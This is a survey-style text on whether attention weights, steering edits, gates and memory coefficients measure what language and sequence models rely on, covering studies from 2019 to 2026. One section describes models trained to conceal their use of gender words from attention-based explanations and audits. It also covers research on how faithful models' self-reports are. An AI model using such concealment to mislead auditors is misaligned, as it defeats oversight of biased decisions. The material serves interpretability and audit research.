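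*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020) replaced learned self-attention in the encoder with seven fixed patterns, based on what earlier research had found in learned attention. *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) fixed self-attention in both the encoder and the decoder, using weights that follow a bell curve over the positions in the sentence and have no learned parameters. These models could translate about as well as ordinary transformers, so learning the self-attention weights made little difference. Cross-attention mattered more, because also reducing it to a single head made the model slightly worse than an ordinary transformer.

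The model does not adapt equally well to all fixed weights. In preliminary experiments for the Gaussian model, giving every word in the encoder the same weight lowered the BLEU score. This is expected mathematically, because a head that weights all words equally produces the same average at every position. Later layers cannot recover from that average which words were neighbours, information that a bell curve preserves.

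The comparison with equal weights is better evidence than the model's overall quality that the model uses the pattern. A model might translate well because its fixed weights are useful or because its other parts compensate for them. These papers are now mainly of historical interest because they cover small models built for one task, but the same comparison would work just as well for ALiBi's fixed penalty on distance.

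### A fixed rule over earlier layers

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, compared weights set by a rule with weights set by training in two language models of the same size, 0.6 billion parameters. In an ordinary transformer, each layer receives the residual stream, in which every earlier contribution has a weight of 1. A newer design called Block Attention Residuals gives each step a weighted average of $S$ earlier states instead, with weights that add up to 1:

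$$h_{\text{next}} = \alpha_1 h_1 + \alpha_2 h_2 + \dots + \alpha_S h_S$$

To save memory, the design groups the 28 layers into eight blocks. A step can use the original token embedding (the vector the model starts from), summaries of completed blocks, and the current state, which is the output of the unfinished block.

One of the two models learned these weights during training. The other was an ordinary transformer that Javadov loaded into the new design only for the test. The public code for the design handles such models with a fixed rule. If $S$ sources are available, the weights are

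$$\alpha_{\text{current}} = \frac{e^{\beta}}{S - 1 + e^{\beta}}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{each other}} = \frac{1}{S - 1 + e^{\beta}}$$

The code sets $\beta$ to 3. The current state then gets a weight of 0.953 with two sources and 0.742 with eight, with an average of 0.840. The input text does not affect these numbers.

Both models answered the same 200 synthetic questions. Each prompt paired two to four names with words, such as colours or shapes, and the model had to pick the word for one of the names from four options. The fixed-rule model was right 56% of the time and the trained one 54%. Javadov then set the weights of one group of sources to zero, scaled up the others to add up to 1 again, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. The table gives these drops and the average weights at the last token of correctly answered prompts. For the trained model, it separates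 the inputs to attention steps from the inputs to MLP steps.

| Source | Fixed rule: weight | Fixed rule: drop | Trained, attention: weight | Trained, attention: drop | Trained, MLP: weight | Trained, MLP: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.042 | 0.001 | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.228 | 6.382 |
| Latest completed block | 0.035 | −0.001 | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| Older completed blocks | 0.083 | 0.020 | 0.368 | 1.885 | 0.083 | −0.193 |
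| Current state | 0.840 | 8.240 | 0.338 | 2.444 | 0.603 | 1.254 |

In the fixed-rule model, the weights rank the sources in the same order as the drops. This supports the rule less than it seems to, because someone wrote the rule to suit the model. The model had learned to work from its current state alone, and when Javadov kept only that state, the log-probability fell by just 0.015. The rule roughly imitates this behavior, which is why the weights fit.

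The effects are also out of proportion to the weights. The current state has about ten times the weight of the older blocks but about 400 times the effect. Part of that effect may come from the test itself, since removing the current state multiplies the remaining weights by about six and gives each layer an input unlike any it received in training.

The trained model's weights don't even reliably rank the inputs by how much the model depends on them. In the MLP steps, the token embedding has a weight of 0.228, well under half that of the current state, but removing it lowers performance by 6.38, compared with 1.25 for removing the current state. The latest completed block receives about 9% of the weight in both kinds of step, but removing it has no detectable effect. Removing the older blocks from the MLP steps even makes the correct answer slightly more likely.

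Averaging may explain some of these mismatches. The weights in the table are averaged over all layers, while almost all of the embedding's effect in the MLP steps comes from the first third of the layers. Fewer sources are available there, so the embedding's weight in those layers may well be higher than its average. Comparing weights and effects layer by layer would be a fairer test. The mismatch for the latest completed block would probably remain, because that block had almost no effect at any depth.

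Javadov cautions that the study covers one simple task and two checkpoints (saved versions of a model), both with modest accuracy, and that a source that seems useless may carry information the model can also get elsewhere. The study also doesn't test the most important case for hand-set weights, a model trained from the start with the rule frozen, which Javadov leaves to future work. These results therefore don't show whether a model would adapt to the rule during training or work around it.

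### Attention steering

A person can also change attention weights while a finished model is running, when training can no longer cancel them. In attention steering, a user marks part of a prompt and the software increases the attention on it. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced a method called PASTA, which scales down the weights of all unmarked tokens in certain heads:

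$$a'_{tj} = \begin{cases} a_{tj}/C_t & \text{if token } j \text{ is marked} \\ s\,a_{tj}/C_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is 0.01, and $C_t$ makes the new weights add up to 1. If the marked words had 10% of a head's attention before, they now have about 92%.

The effects were large. On LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, the average score over four tasks rose from 67.3 to 95.5. In one task, the model reads a biography and must give the person's occupation in JSON, a data format. Marking the instruction raised the share of valid JSON from 60% to 97%. Putting asterisks around the instruction in the text instead lowered it to 19%.

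These results show that attention weights can control a model's output, at least in some heads. Zhang and colleagues chose the heads by steering each one separately on up to 1,000 examples per task and keeping those that improved the results on several tasks. When they steered every head, LLaMA-7B did worse on the JSON task than with no steering. Changing a weight in an arbitrary head is therefore not a reliable way to set how important part of the input is to the model, even though every head uses the same formula.

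Increasing attention to the marked words can also make a model use the rest of the input less. In another model, GPT-J, steering raised the share of outputs that were valid JSON from 29% to 92%, but the share with the right occupation fell from 25% to 19%. The instruction had more influence on the output, and the biography apparently had less.

A newer method adds emphasis before the model computes its attention weights, which makes it compatible with fast software that never stores them all. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, edit the key $k_j$ of each marked token:

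$$k'_j = k_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g^{+} P^{+} k_j + g^{-} P^{-} k_j\right)$$

The matrices $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ each keep only the part of the key that lies along certain directions, and $g^{+}$ and $g^{-}$ set the strength of the edit. Li and colleagues found these directions by comparing the keys of the same passages when the prompt contained a relevant question, an irrelevant question or no question. They call the result a "relevance subspace". They edit only heads whose keys change enough between relevant and irrelevant questions.

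In one test, the model receives an old fact and a new one, for example that someone used to play basketball professionally but now plays baseball. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Steering towards the new fact raised Qwen3-4B's score from 45.0 to 99.0, slightly above PASTA's 97.2.

A control experiment casts some doubt on the name "relevance". When Li and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones, Qwen3-4B still scored 95.0, so random directions account for over 90% of the gain. A random projection still keeps part of the original key. Adding that part back tends to make the key longer, which may be enough to raise attention scores that were already positive. A longer key would therefore explain most of the Qwen3-4B result as well as relevance does. On Gemma3-12B, random directions raised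 the score only from 45.3 to 63.1, compared with 98.9 for the learned ones, so the learned directions clearly do something extra in that model.

Emphasis can work without increasing attention on the emphasised words. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *It Is Not About What You Say*, compared PASTA with simple text markers on questions about a passage. PASTA gave the best result in only 6 of 24 comparisons. They also measured the average attention on marked text and found no clear relation to accuracy. For GPT-2 Large, marking the question with quotation marks instead of asterisks raised accuracy from 22.1% to 29.7%, but attention on the question stayed at 0.0078 per token. Marking the passage with a tag containing the word "emphasize" instead of quotation marks raised accuracy from 41.2% to 46.7%, while attention on the passage fell. Averages over all heads could hide a change in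 the few that matter, so this doesn't rule out a role for attention. But a marker's success isn't evidence that the model attended more to the marked text.

Steering gives strong evidence on the second of the four questions, whether the output depends on the weight. It gives weaker evidence on whether a model's own weights measure importance before anyone changes them, because forcing a weight to a new value can change the output even though something else may have determined the output before.

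### The coefficients in a memory formula

Training can't cancel the coefficients in *Generative Agents* either, since they only affect which memories the language model reads. The model can ignore those memories, but it can't use any that the formula leaves out.

The designers ran ablations on other parts of the system. They had 100 people rank interview answers by how believable they were, and converted the rankings into scores on a scale similar to chess ratings. The full system scored 29.9. It scored 26.9 without reflections, which are the general conclusions that characters draw from their memories. It scored 25.6 without reflections or plans, and 21.2 without any memories. These results support giving the characters memories, plans and reflections. But none of the versions changed a coefficient, so the results don't show whether setting all three to 1 is better than any other choice,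 or whether the importance term helps at all.

Later work has changed the coefficients without isolating their effects. *Measure Before You Manage* compares its version of the formula with a method that compresses old memories, but the two also differ in what they can retrieve, and the paper calls this a comparison of whole mechanisms. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) criticizes the original weights for being fixed by hand and learns seven weights from performance on a later task. Learned weights may well work better, but replacing the whole formula would not show what effect the old importance coefficient had.

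Equal coefficients also don't give the three terms equal influence, because the scaling turns each term's lowest value into 0 and its highest into 1. Recency falls by only 0.5% per hour, so over a two-day simulation it drops from 1 to about 0.79, and the scaling stretches that small range almost fivefold. The scaling can also shrink differences in importance. If most memories are rated from 1 to 3 and a single one is rated 10, the ordinary memories end up between 0 and 0.22. A twelve-hour difference in recency can then outweigh the difference between importance ratings of 1 and 3.

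The coefficients may also have no effect. The system gives the model the top-ranked memories that fit into its context window, the amount of text it can read at once. If every memory fits, any coefficients select the same ones. A long log was unlikely to fit in the 2023 model's window, but *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* notes that context windows now reach one or two million tokens. Designers still have reasons to include only some memories, such as cost and models' tendency to miss things in the middle of a long text, and the coefficients can matter when some are left out.

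The system uses importance ratings in two places, and a tester would have to change each separately. The first is in selecting memories, where a tester could set the importance coefficient to 0, count how many of the selected memories change, and see whether the characters act differently. The second is in forming reflections, which the characters do whenever the ratings of recent events add up to more than 150. That rule doesn't use the coefficient.

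The name "importance" is also misleading, because the prompt behind the rating asks for a memory's "likely poignancy", from 1 for brushing teeth to 10 for a break-up. An event can be important without being poignant. For example, one of the interview questions tells a character that its breakfast is burning. Breakfast is a standard example of a mundane event, but a burning breakfast matters more for the next few minutes than an old break-up.

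### Training a model to match people's annotations

So far the person has supplied a number and left the model to deal with it. Designers can also make the desired weights part of what training rewards. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, did this for a model that reads a sentence and predicts how one person or thing regards or affects another. In "I respect my collaborator", for example, an annotator would mark "respect" as the reason for a positive label. The training objective was

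$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(A \,\|\, \hat{A})$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's attention $\hat{A}$ is from a target $A$ that divides all the attention equally among the marked words.

The annotations made the model more accurate at telling positive from negative relations. Accuracy rose from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF, a data set about helping and harming, and from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA, a data set about opinions that also has a neutral class. To test whether the new attention weights were also faithful, Zhong and colleagues masked one word at a time to find the word whose removal reduced the model's confidence most. They then counted how many words a reader would have to check, starting from the highest attention weight, before reaching that word.

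On GFBF, the count for correct predictions fell from 8.5 to 2.0, and 100 annotated examples were enough for nearly all of the improvement. On MPQA, training made the attention more plausible. People judged the trained attention to be the better explanation in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained attention in 18.0%, with the rest tied. But the trained attention was still unfaithful. A reader had to check 17 words on average to find the most influential one, and the words ranked above it held 69% of the attention, compared with about 50% for a random ranking.

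Zhong and colleagues suspect that the length of the annotations explains the difference. Those in GFBF average fewer than two words, while those in MPQA average more than four and often include words the model doesn't need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it by shortening the MPQA annotations. The GFBF result shows that a model can come to rely on the words a person considers important. Confirming that it does takes a separate check, because attention matched the annotations more closely on both datasets.

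Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Learning*, tried to avoid the problem by training a different number. They used the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a word's vector changes slightly, and added a penalty whenever a marked word had a negative one:

$$\lambda \sum_i \max\Big(0,\; -Z_i \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}\Big)$$

$Z_i$ is 1 for marked words and 0 for all others, and $j$ runs over the entries of the word's vector. A gradient is closer to what people mean by influence than an attention weight is, so one might expect training it to change what the model relies on.

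On ACE, a data set about detecting events in news sentences, the share of marked words with a positive gradient rose from 62% in the ordinary model to 99% in the specially trained one. Ghaeini and colleagues then deleted the marked words. The ordinary model lost 32.6% of the events it had detected, and the specially trained one lost 40.9%. On a question-answering data set based on children's books, the positive share rose from 52% to 98%, but the loss after deletion rose only from 60.4% to 61.8%. Reliance on the marked words grew, but by much less than the positive share, which training had targeted. A score that a model is trained to improve needs to be checked against a measure that training did not reward, and deleting the words is a good one.

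### Random preferences in a language model

The strongest evidence that a model can take on weights chosen from outside comes from an experiment in which the weights never appeared in the model or its training text. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between flats. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute got a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100. The decision-maker chose the option $o$ with the higher total:

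$$\max_{o \in \{a, b\}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all. They then gave the models 5,000 new pairs of options and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained the models' choices. The correlation between the assigned and estimated weights was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match.

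This result is very different from that of the three-input model, where training cancelled the weights, because the targets were different. The three-input model had to output a plain sum, so any departure from equal weights made it less accurate. If its target had been $0.6x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3$, the best multipliers would all have been 1, and training would have kept the hand-set weights. The language models likewise had to follow the random weights to predict the choices. The match was still imperfect, and Plunkett and colleagues suggest that the deviations plausibly reflect common-sense preferences the models already had, such as for larger flats.

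They also asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, in separate conversations so that the models could not see their earlier choices. These reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the same models without the special training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about what people like can't explain the reports. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 when tested on decision-makers left out of those examples. For preferences that nobody had trained into the models, it raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71.

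The same decision thus has three sets of weights, which are those assigned by hand, those estimated from the model's choices, and those the model reports. The choices are the best evidence of what the model uses. The original reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights estimated from choices, so they accounted for only about 29% of the variation in those weights, rising to about 55% after extra training. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models inspect their own workings, since training on the choices may have taught them to give matching descriptions as a side effect. A developer who needs to know how a model weighs price against safety is therefore better off estimating the weights from its choices between pairs of options and treating its own account as a hypothesis.

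## Whether a larger learned weight means a larger effect

Training sets most of the weights in a sequence model. Because it adjusts them to improve the output, they seem a better measure of importance than numbers a designer picks. In 2019 several groups, partly in reply to one another, tested this idea on attention weights. A larger weight often went with a larger effect, but how reliably depended on what the weight multiplied.

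### Comparing attention with other scores

Most of these experiments used a type of classifier older than the transformer. A recurrent network called a BiLSTM reads a text word by word, once in each direction, and produces a vector for each word, called its hidden state. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and the classifier bases its answer on the weighted sum. Because there is only one set of weights, this is about the simplest case in which someone could read attention as importance.

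Jain and Wallace first checked whether the weights agreed with two other importance scores. One was the gradient, and the other, called leave-one-out, was the change in the output after deleting a word. For each text they ranked the words by attention and by the other score, then measured the agreement with Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

$C$ is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

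On film reviews, the average $\tau$ between the attention and leave-one-out rankings was about 0.30, which means they agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. On discharge summaries used to recognise diabetes, $\tau$ was around 0.4. On posts about baseball or hockey, it was only 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other.

Jain and Wallace also replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately. The agreement between attention and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews, and from 0.17 to 0.84 on a question-answering task that requires combining two facts. This may be the most useful result in the paper, because the attention layer worked the same way in both networks. The difference was that each weight now multiplied a vector containing information about only one word.

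Long texts contain many irrelevant words, whose ranking is mostly noise, and this may have lowered $\tau$. Jain and Wallace accept this possibility, but the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was usually much higher. They do not rule out that attention agrees with the other scores on the few most important words.

Jain and Wallace then changed the weights directly. For each text, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The model gave one film review, which included the phrase "what a waste of time", a 0.01 probability of being positive. The word "waste" had a large weight, but shuffling typically changed the output by just 0.006. The change was also small for many other texts, even when one word had most of the weight. The clearest exception was the records of patients whom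 the model classified as diabetic, where shuffling often changed the output a lot. They suspect that a few words in those records are such strong evidence that the model needs to attend to them.

In its last experiment, "Attention is not Explanation" searched for the attention weights that differed most from the learned ones while keeping the output within 0.01 of the original. It measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the search came close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the model's output stayed at 0.01.

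### Zeroing weights until the decision changes

Deleting a word from the input also changes the hidden states of the words around it, so a leave-one-out test measures more than the effect of the attention layer. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested that layer alone by keeping every hidden state fixed, setting some attention weights to zero, and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. They describe this test as the lowest standard attention could be expected to meet, since it ignores everything the model does before the attention layer.

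Their main model classifies a document by applying attention to the words of each sentence, then to the sentences. They tested the sentence weights. Removing the sentence with the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. On questions from Yahoo Answers, which the model sorted into ten topics, removing the top sentence changed the decision in 9.2% of cases, compared with 1.8% for a random sentence. The weights therefore contained some information about effects, but in about 90% of cases neither removal changed the decision.

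This doesn't necessarily mean the weights are wrong, because a model can have more evidence than it needs. If three sentences in a question are about football, the model can lose any one of them and still choose "sports". Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in order of weight, largest first, until the decision changed. If attention ranks items well, this should take few removals. They compared this order with three others: random, by gradient (how fast the model's confidence changes with each weight), and by the product of gradient and weight.

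The attention order often did better than the random order, but usually worse than the gradient order. For 10 of the 16 models with a network that mixes context into the hidden states, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. The models that attended to individual words could also lose a surprisingly large share of those words, including the ones with the largest weights, before their decision changed.

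The amount of context mattered here too. Decisions changed much sooner when each hidden state could draw on only two neighbours on either side, and sooner still when it contained no context at all. In the models without context, attention generally did at least as well as gradients. Together with Jain and Wallace's results for a simpler network, this suggests that much of the problem arises before the attention layer. A BiLSTM can spread the evidence from one word over many hidden states, so the weight on any one of them matters less.

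### Comparing whole trained models

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that weights overwritten separately for each text may be ones no trained model would produce. They proposed four tests that avoid this problem and ran them on the two-class classification tasks.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the model needs attention at all by training the same BiLSTM with equal weights on every word. On the two news tasks this made almost no difference, and they dropped both, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One of these was the baseball and hockey task, where Jain and Wallace had found the weakest correlations. Those correlations may therefore be poor evidence about models that do depend on their attention weights.

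The second test measured how much the weights vary between ordinary training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were quite stable on short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so it is less impressive that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights for those patients.

For the third test, they trained a single model to imitate the original's outputs on all texts while using different attention weights. Its training objective was

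$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the total variation distance, half the summed absolute difference between the new model's output probabilities $\hat{y}_a$ and the original's $\hat{y}_b$. The second rewards the new model for moving its attention weights $\alpha_a$ away from the original weights $\alpha_b$. On long film reviews, one such model's attention weights diverged from the original's by an average of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, and the model was as accurate as the original. On the diabetes task, the same setting produced a divergence of 0.646, but the score fell from the original model's 0.775 to 0.690.

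The last test was whether the weights help a different model. Wiegreffe and Pinter used them as fixed weights in both training and testing a simple network that processes each word separately. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Network | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
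|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM | Equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word | Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word | Its own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word | From the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word | From the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the network's own learned weights did. The imitating model's weights gave worse results than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention weights capture some measure of word importance that does not depend on the model.

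That conclusion seems right about the task. The test shows that words with large weights help to predict the correct label, but not whether the BiLSTM itself relied on them. The two can differ, as the imitating model for long film reviews shows. It classified the reviews as well as the original did, although its weights were a poor guide to which words were informative, so it must have got the information about those words in some other way.

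### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, made that gap as large as they could. They chose a set of words that a model needed for its task, then added a penalty for attending to them:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_i \alpha_i m_i\Big)$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 for a forbidden word and 0 for any other, so the sum is the total attention on forbidden words. The penalty is 0 when this total is 0 and grows without limit as it approaches 1.

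In one task, a model read a short biography and decided whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers strengthened this pattern so that models would use gender. The forbidden words were those that reveal gender, such as "she" and "Mr". In another task, the model had to identify a person's gender from pronouns. In a third, it judged the sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the whole review was forbidden. The table gives the results for a moderate penalty. BERT is a transformer from 2018 that reads a whole text at once.

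| Task and model | Attention on forbidden words, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Accuracy without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 50.3% → 0.08% | 96.4% → 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Gender, word vectors only | 99.2% → 3.4% | 100% → 99.4% | 66.8% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 59.0% → below 0.01% | 90.8% → 90.9% | 50.4% |
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 77.7% → 0.04% | 76.9% → 60.6% | 49.1% |

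In the first three rows, the models were more accurate than they could have been without the forbidden words, so they must still have used those words. The BiLSTM in the last row lost much of its accuracy, and Pruthi and colleagues suspect it was too small to meet both goals.

Three graduate students also looked at the occupation model's attention. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary attention, and none when they saw the manipulated attention. They still rated the manipulated attention 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary attention. The sample is tiny, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

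Pruthi and colleagues found that the models got around the penalty in two ways. The BiLSTM moved the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. It still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time when the researchers set the attention on pronouns to zero. The model that used only word vectors could not move information between words, so it learned much longer vectors for the forbidden words, which compensated for their small weights. Setting those weights to zero reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

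These results are strong evidence that a small attention weight can go with a large effect. They don't show how often this happens in models not trained to hide anything, since ordinary training has no such penalty. They matter mainly for audits. If a company shows an auditor that its hiring model gives gendered words almost no attention weight, the auditor needs to know how the company trained the model, or to remove those words and see what changes.

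### Why the size of a weight can mislead

The longer vectors in that last model point to a general problem. An attention weight is one of two factors that determine how much a token adds to a head's output. The other is the vector that it multiplies, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They write the output of a head as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

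where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's final matrix multiplication. The length of a token's contribution is therefore its weight times the length of $f(x_j)$. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, more than five times as much.

That example is extreme. Kobayashi and colleagues found that vector lengths in BERT typically differed from their head's average by about 22%. In the head with the most variation, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. So for most pairs of words, the weights would still give a reasonable idea of which word contributes more to a head's output.

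But the exceptions were systematic. Many heads give a very large weight to the separator at the end of each passage in BERT's input, yet earlier researchers had found that changing this weight hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and length, which would be −1 if one ranking were the reverse of the other, was −0.69 for separators and only −0.06 for ordinary words. A head apparently gives its weight to the separator when it has nothing useful to add, because its weights must sum to one.

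BERT also gives common words shorter vectors instead of smaller attention weights. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, while rarity and attention weight were almost unrelated.

Kobayashi and colleagues then used weighted lengths to match words in German sentences with words in their English translations. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0%, compared with 29.8% for weights alone. This is better evidence that the scores are plausible than that they are faithful, since the matches were judged against ones made by people. A long contribution can also have no effect on the answer if another contribution cancels it or later layers don't use it.

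Even a correct measure of contributions applies to positions, and the vector at a position in a transformer soon includes much information from other words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each vector in BERT. A token's median share of the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share in 30% of cases. So when a head in a late layer attends to the position of "garden", it mostly receives information from the rest of the text.

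Even after mixing, Brunner and colleagues could identify 93% of the input tokens from the last layer's vectors with a simple linear transformation. So it is reasonable to say which word a position belongs to, but not to assume that the weight on that position measures the word's effect.

They also proved that several sets of attention weights can produce exactly the same output from a head. In BERT, each head combines value vectors of 64 numbers. A text of 128 tokens has 128 weights, and keeping the output the same imposes 64 conditions on them. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 adds one more. That leaves at least 63 independent directions in which the weights can change without any effect on the output:

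$$(A + \tilde{A})\,T = A\,T$$

The rows of $T$ are the vectors that the head adds up, $A$ contains its weights, and $\tilde{A}$ is a change to the weights that leaves the sum the same. Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect, and call the rest "effective attention". It is the same as ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, but the two become less similar for longer texts. In BERT's middle layers, the subtraction removed the large weights on the separator token. Effective attention weights can be negative, so they can't be read as shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a correction that keeps the weights positive and adding up to 1.

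The proof does not show that the model could have produced the other weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores how a model computes its weights from query and key vectors of limited dimension. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar objection to the weights that Jain and Wallace found.

Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show that an input counts against an answer, as the word "questionable" did in the earlier sentiment example. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often the largest weight falls on such an input. They removed the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model became more confident in its original answer. If it did, that input had been counting against the answer.

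With raw attention weights, this happened in 31% of cases on restaurant and business reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on questions about images. If the top input were equally likely to help or hurt, the figure would be 50%. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, lowered the rates to 2%, 3% and 6%.

The missing sign is only part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues also multiplied the weights by the size of the gradient alone, which adds no information about direction, and the rate on news articles still fell from 28% to 7%. Raw attention must often have ranked the wrong input first, one whose effect was so weak that its direction may have been close to arbitrary. Multiplying by the vector's length, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, did not solve the problem, since lengths are never negative either.

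### Gates that rank features almost backwards

Gates might seem easier to interpret than attention, because a gate can multiply a named input directly. Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*. They used a standard model of a small region of brain tissue to simulate EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They then trained a neural network to estimate four of the simulation's settings, such as how strongly groups of neurons were connected.

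The network receives seven summary statistics of the signal from each of five electrodes, not the recording itself. It is therefore not a sequence model, and the results may not carry over to gates inside one. The comparison is still unusually clear, because there are only seven features and the correct answers are known.

The researchers scaled each statistic $z_i$ to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A small additional network produced a gate value $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 for each statistic, and the main network received $z_i \alpha_i$ instead of $z_i$. The researchers tried both independent sigmoid gates and softmax gates, whose values sum to 1. They used the average of $|z_i|\,\alpha_i$ as the importance score.

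For comparison, they removed one statistic at a time, retrained the whole network from scratch, and measured how much $R^2$ fell. They repeated everything with nine random seeds.

| Statistic | Drop in $R^2$ without it | Sigmoid gate: score (rank) | Softmax gate: score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 0.343 (7) | 0.094 (6) |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 0.349 (6) | 0.087 (7) |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 0.451 (4) | 0.123 (5) |
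| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 0.471 (3) | 0.124 (4) |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 0.595 (1) | 0.126 (2) |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 0.594 (2) | 0.132 (1) |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 0.443 (5) | 0.124 (3) |

Total signal power mattered about five times as much as any other statistic, but it came last in one gate ranking and second to last in the other. The average rank correlation between gate scores and ablation was −0.61 for sigmoid gates and −0.56 for softmax gates. Poor model fit does not explain the negative correlation, since $R^2$ was 0.791 without gates, 0.792 with sigmoid gates and 0.761 with softmax gates. The two kinds of gate largely agreed (correlation 0.64), so comparing them would have seemed to confirm the wrong ranking.

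Using the gate values alone, without the factor $|z_i|$, gave weaker negative correlations of −0.30 and −0.21, so part of the reversal came from how the researchers built the score. All seven statistics have the same standard deviation, but a statistic with a few extreme values has a smaller average absolute value, which lowers its score even if its gate is fully open.

Deshmukh and colleagues do not establish what the gate values reflected instead. One possibility is that later layers multiply a small input back up, as described for hand-set weights. A low gate on total signal power would then have little effect on how much the network uses it.

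The two measures may also measure different things. Retraining shows how well a new network can perform without a statistic. Dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility both describe how fast the signal oscillates, so a new network may easily replace either one with the other, even if the original network relies heavily on both. This could explain their small drops in $R^2$, but not the low scores for total signal power. Setting a statistic to its average in the trained network, without retraining, would help to separate these explanations.

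### Predicting the effect of ablations from attention

Unlike the 2019 classifiers, large language models have hundreds of attention heads or more, so an analyst who wants a single score per word has to combine them. Analysts often average them, but this can hide the heads that matter.

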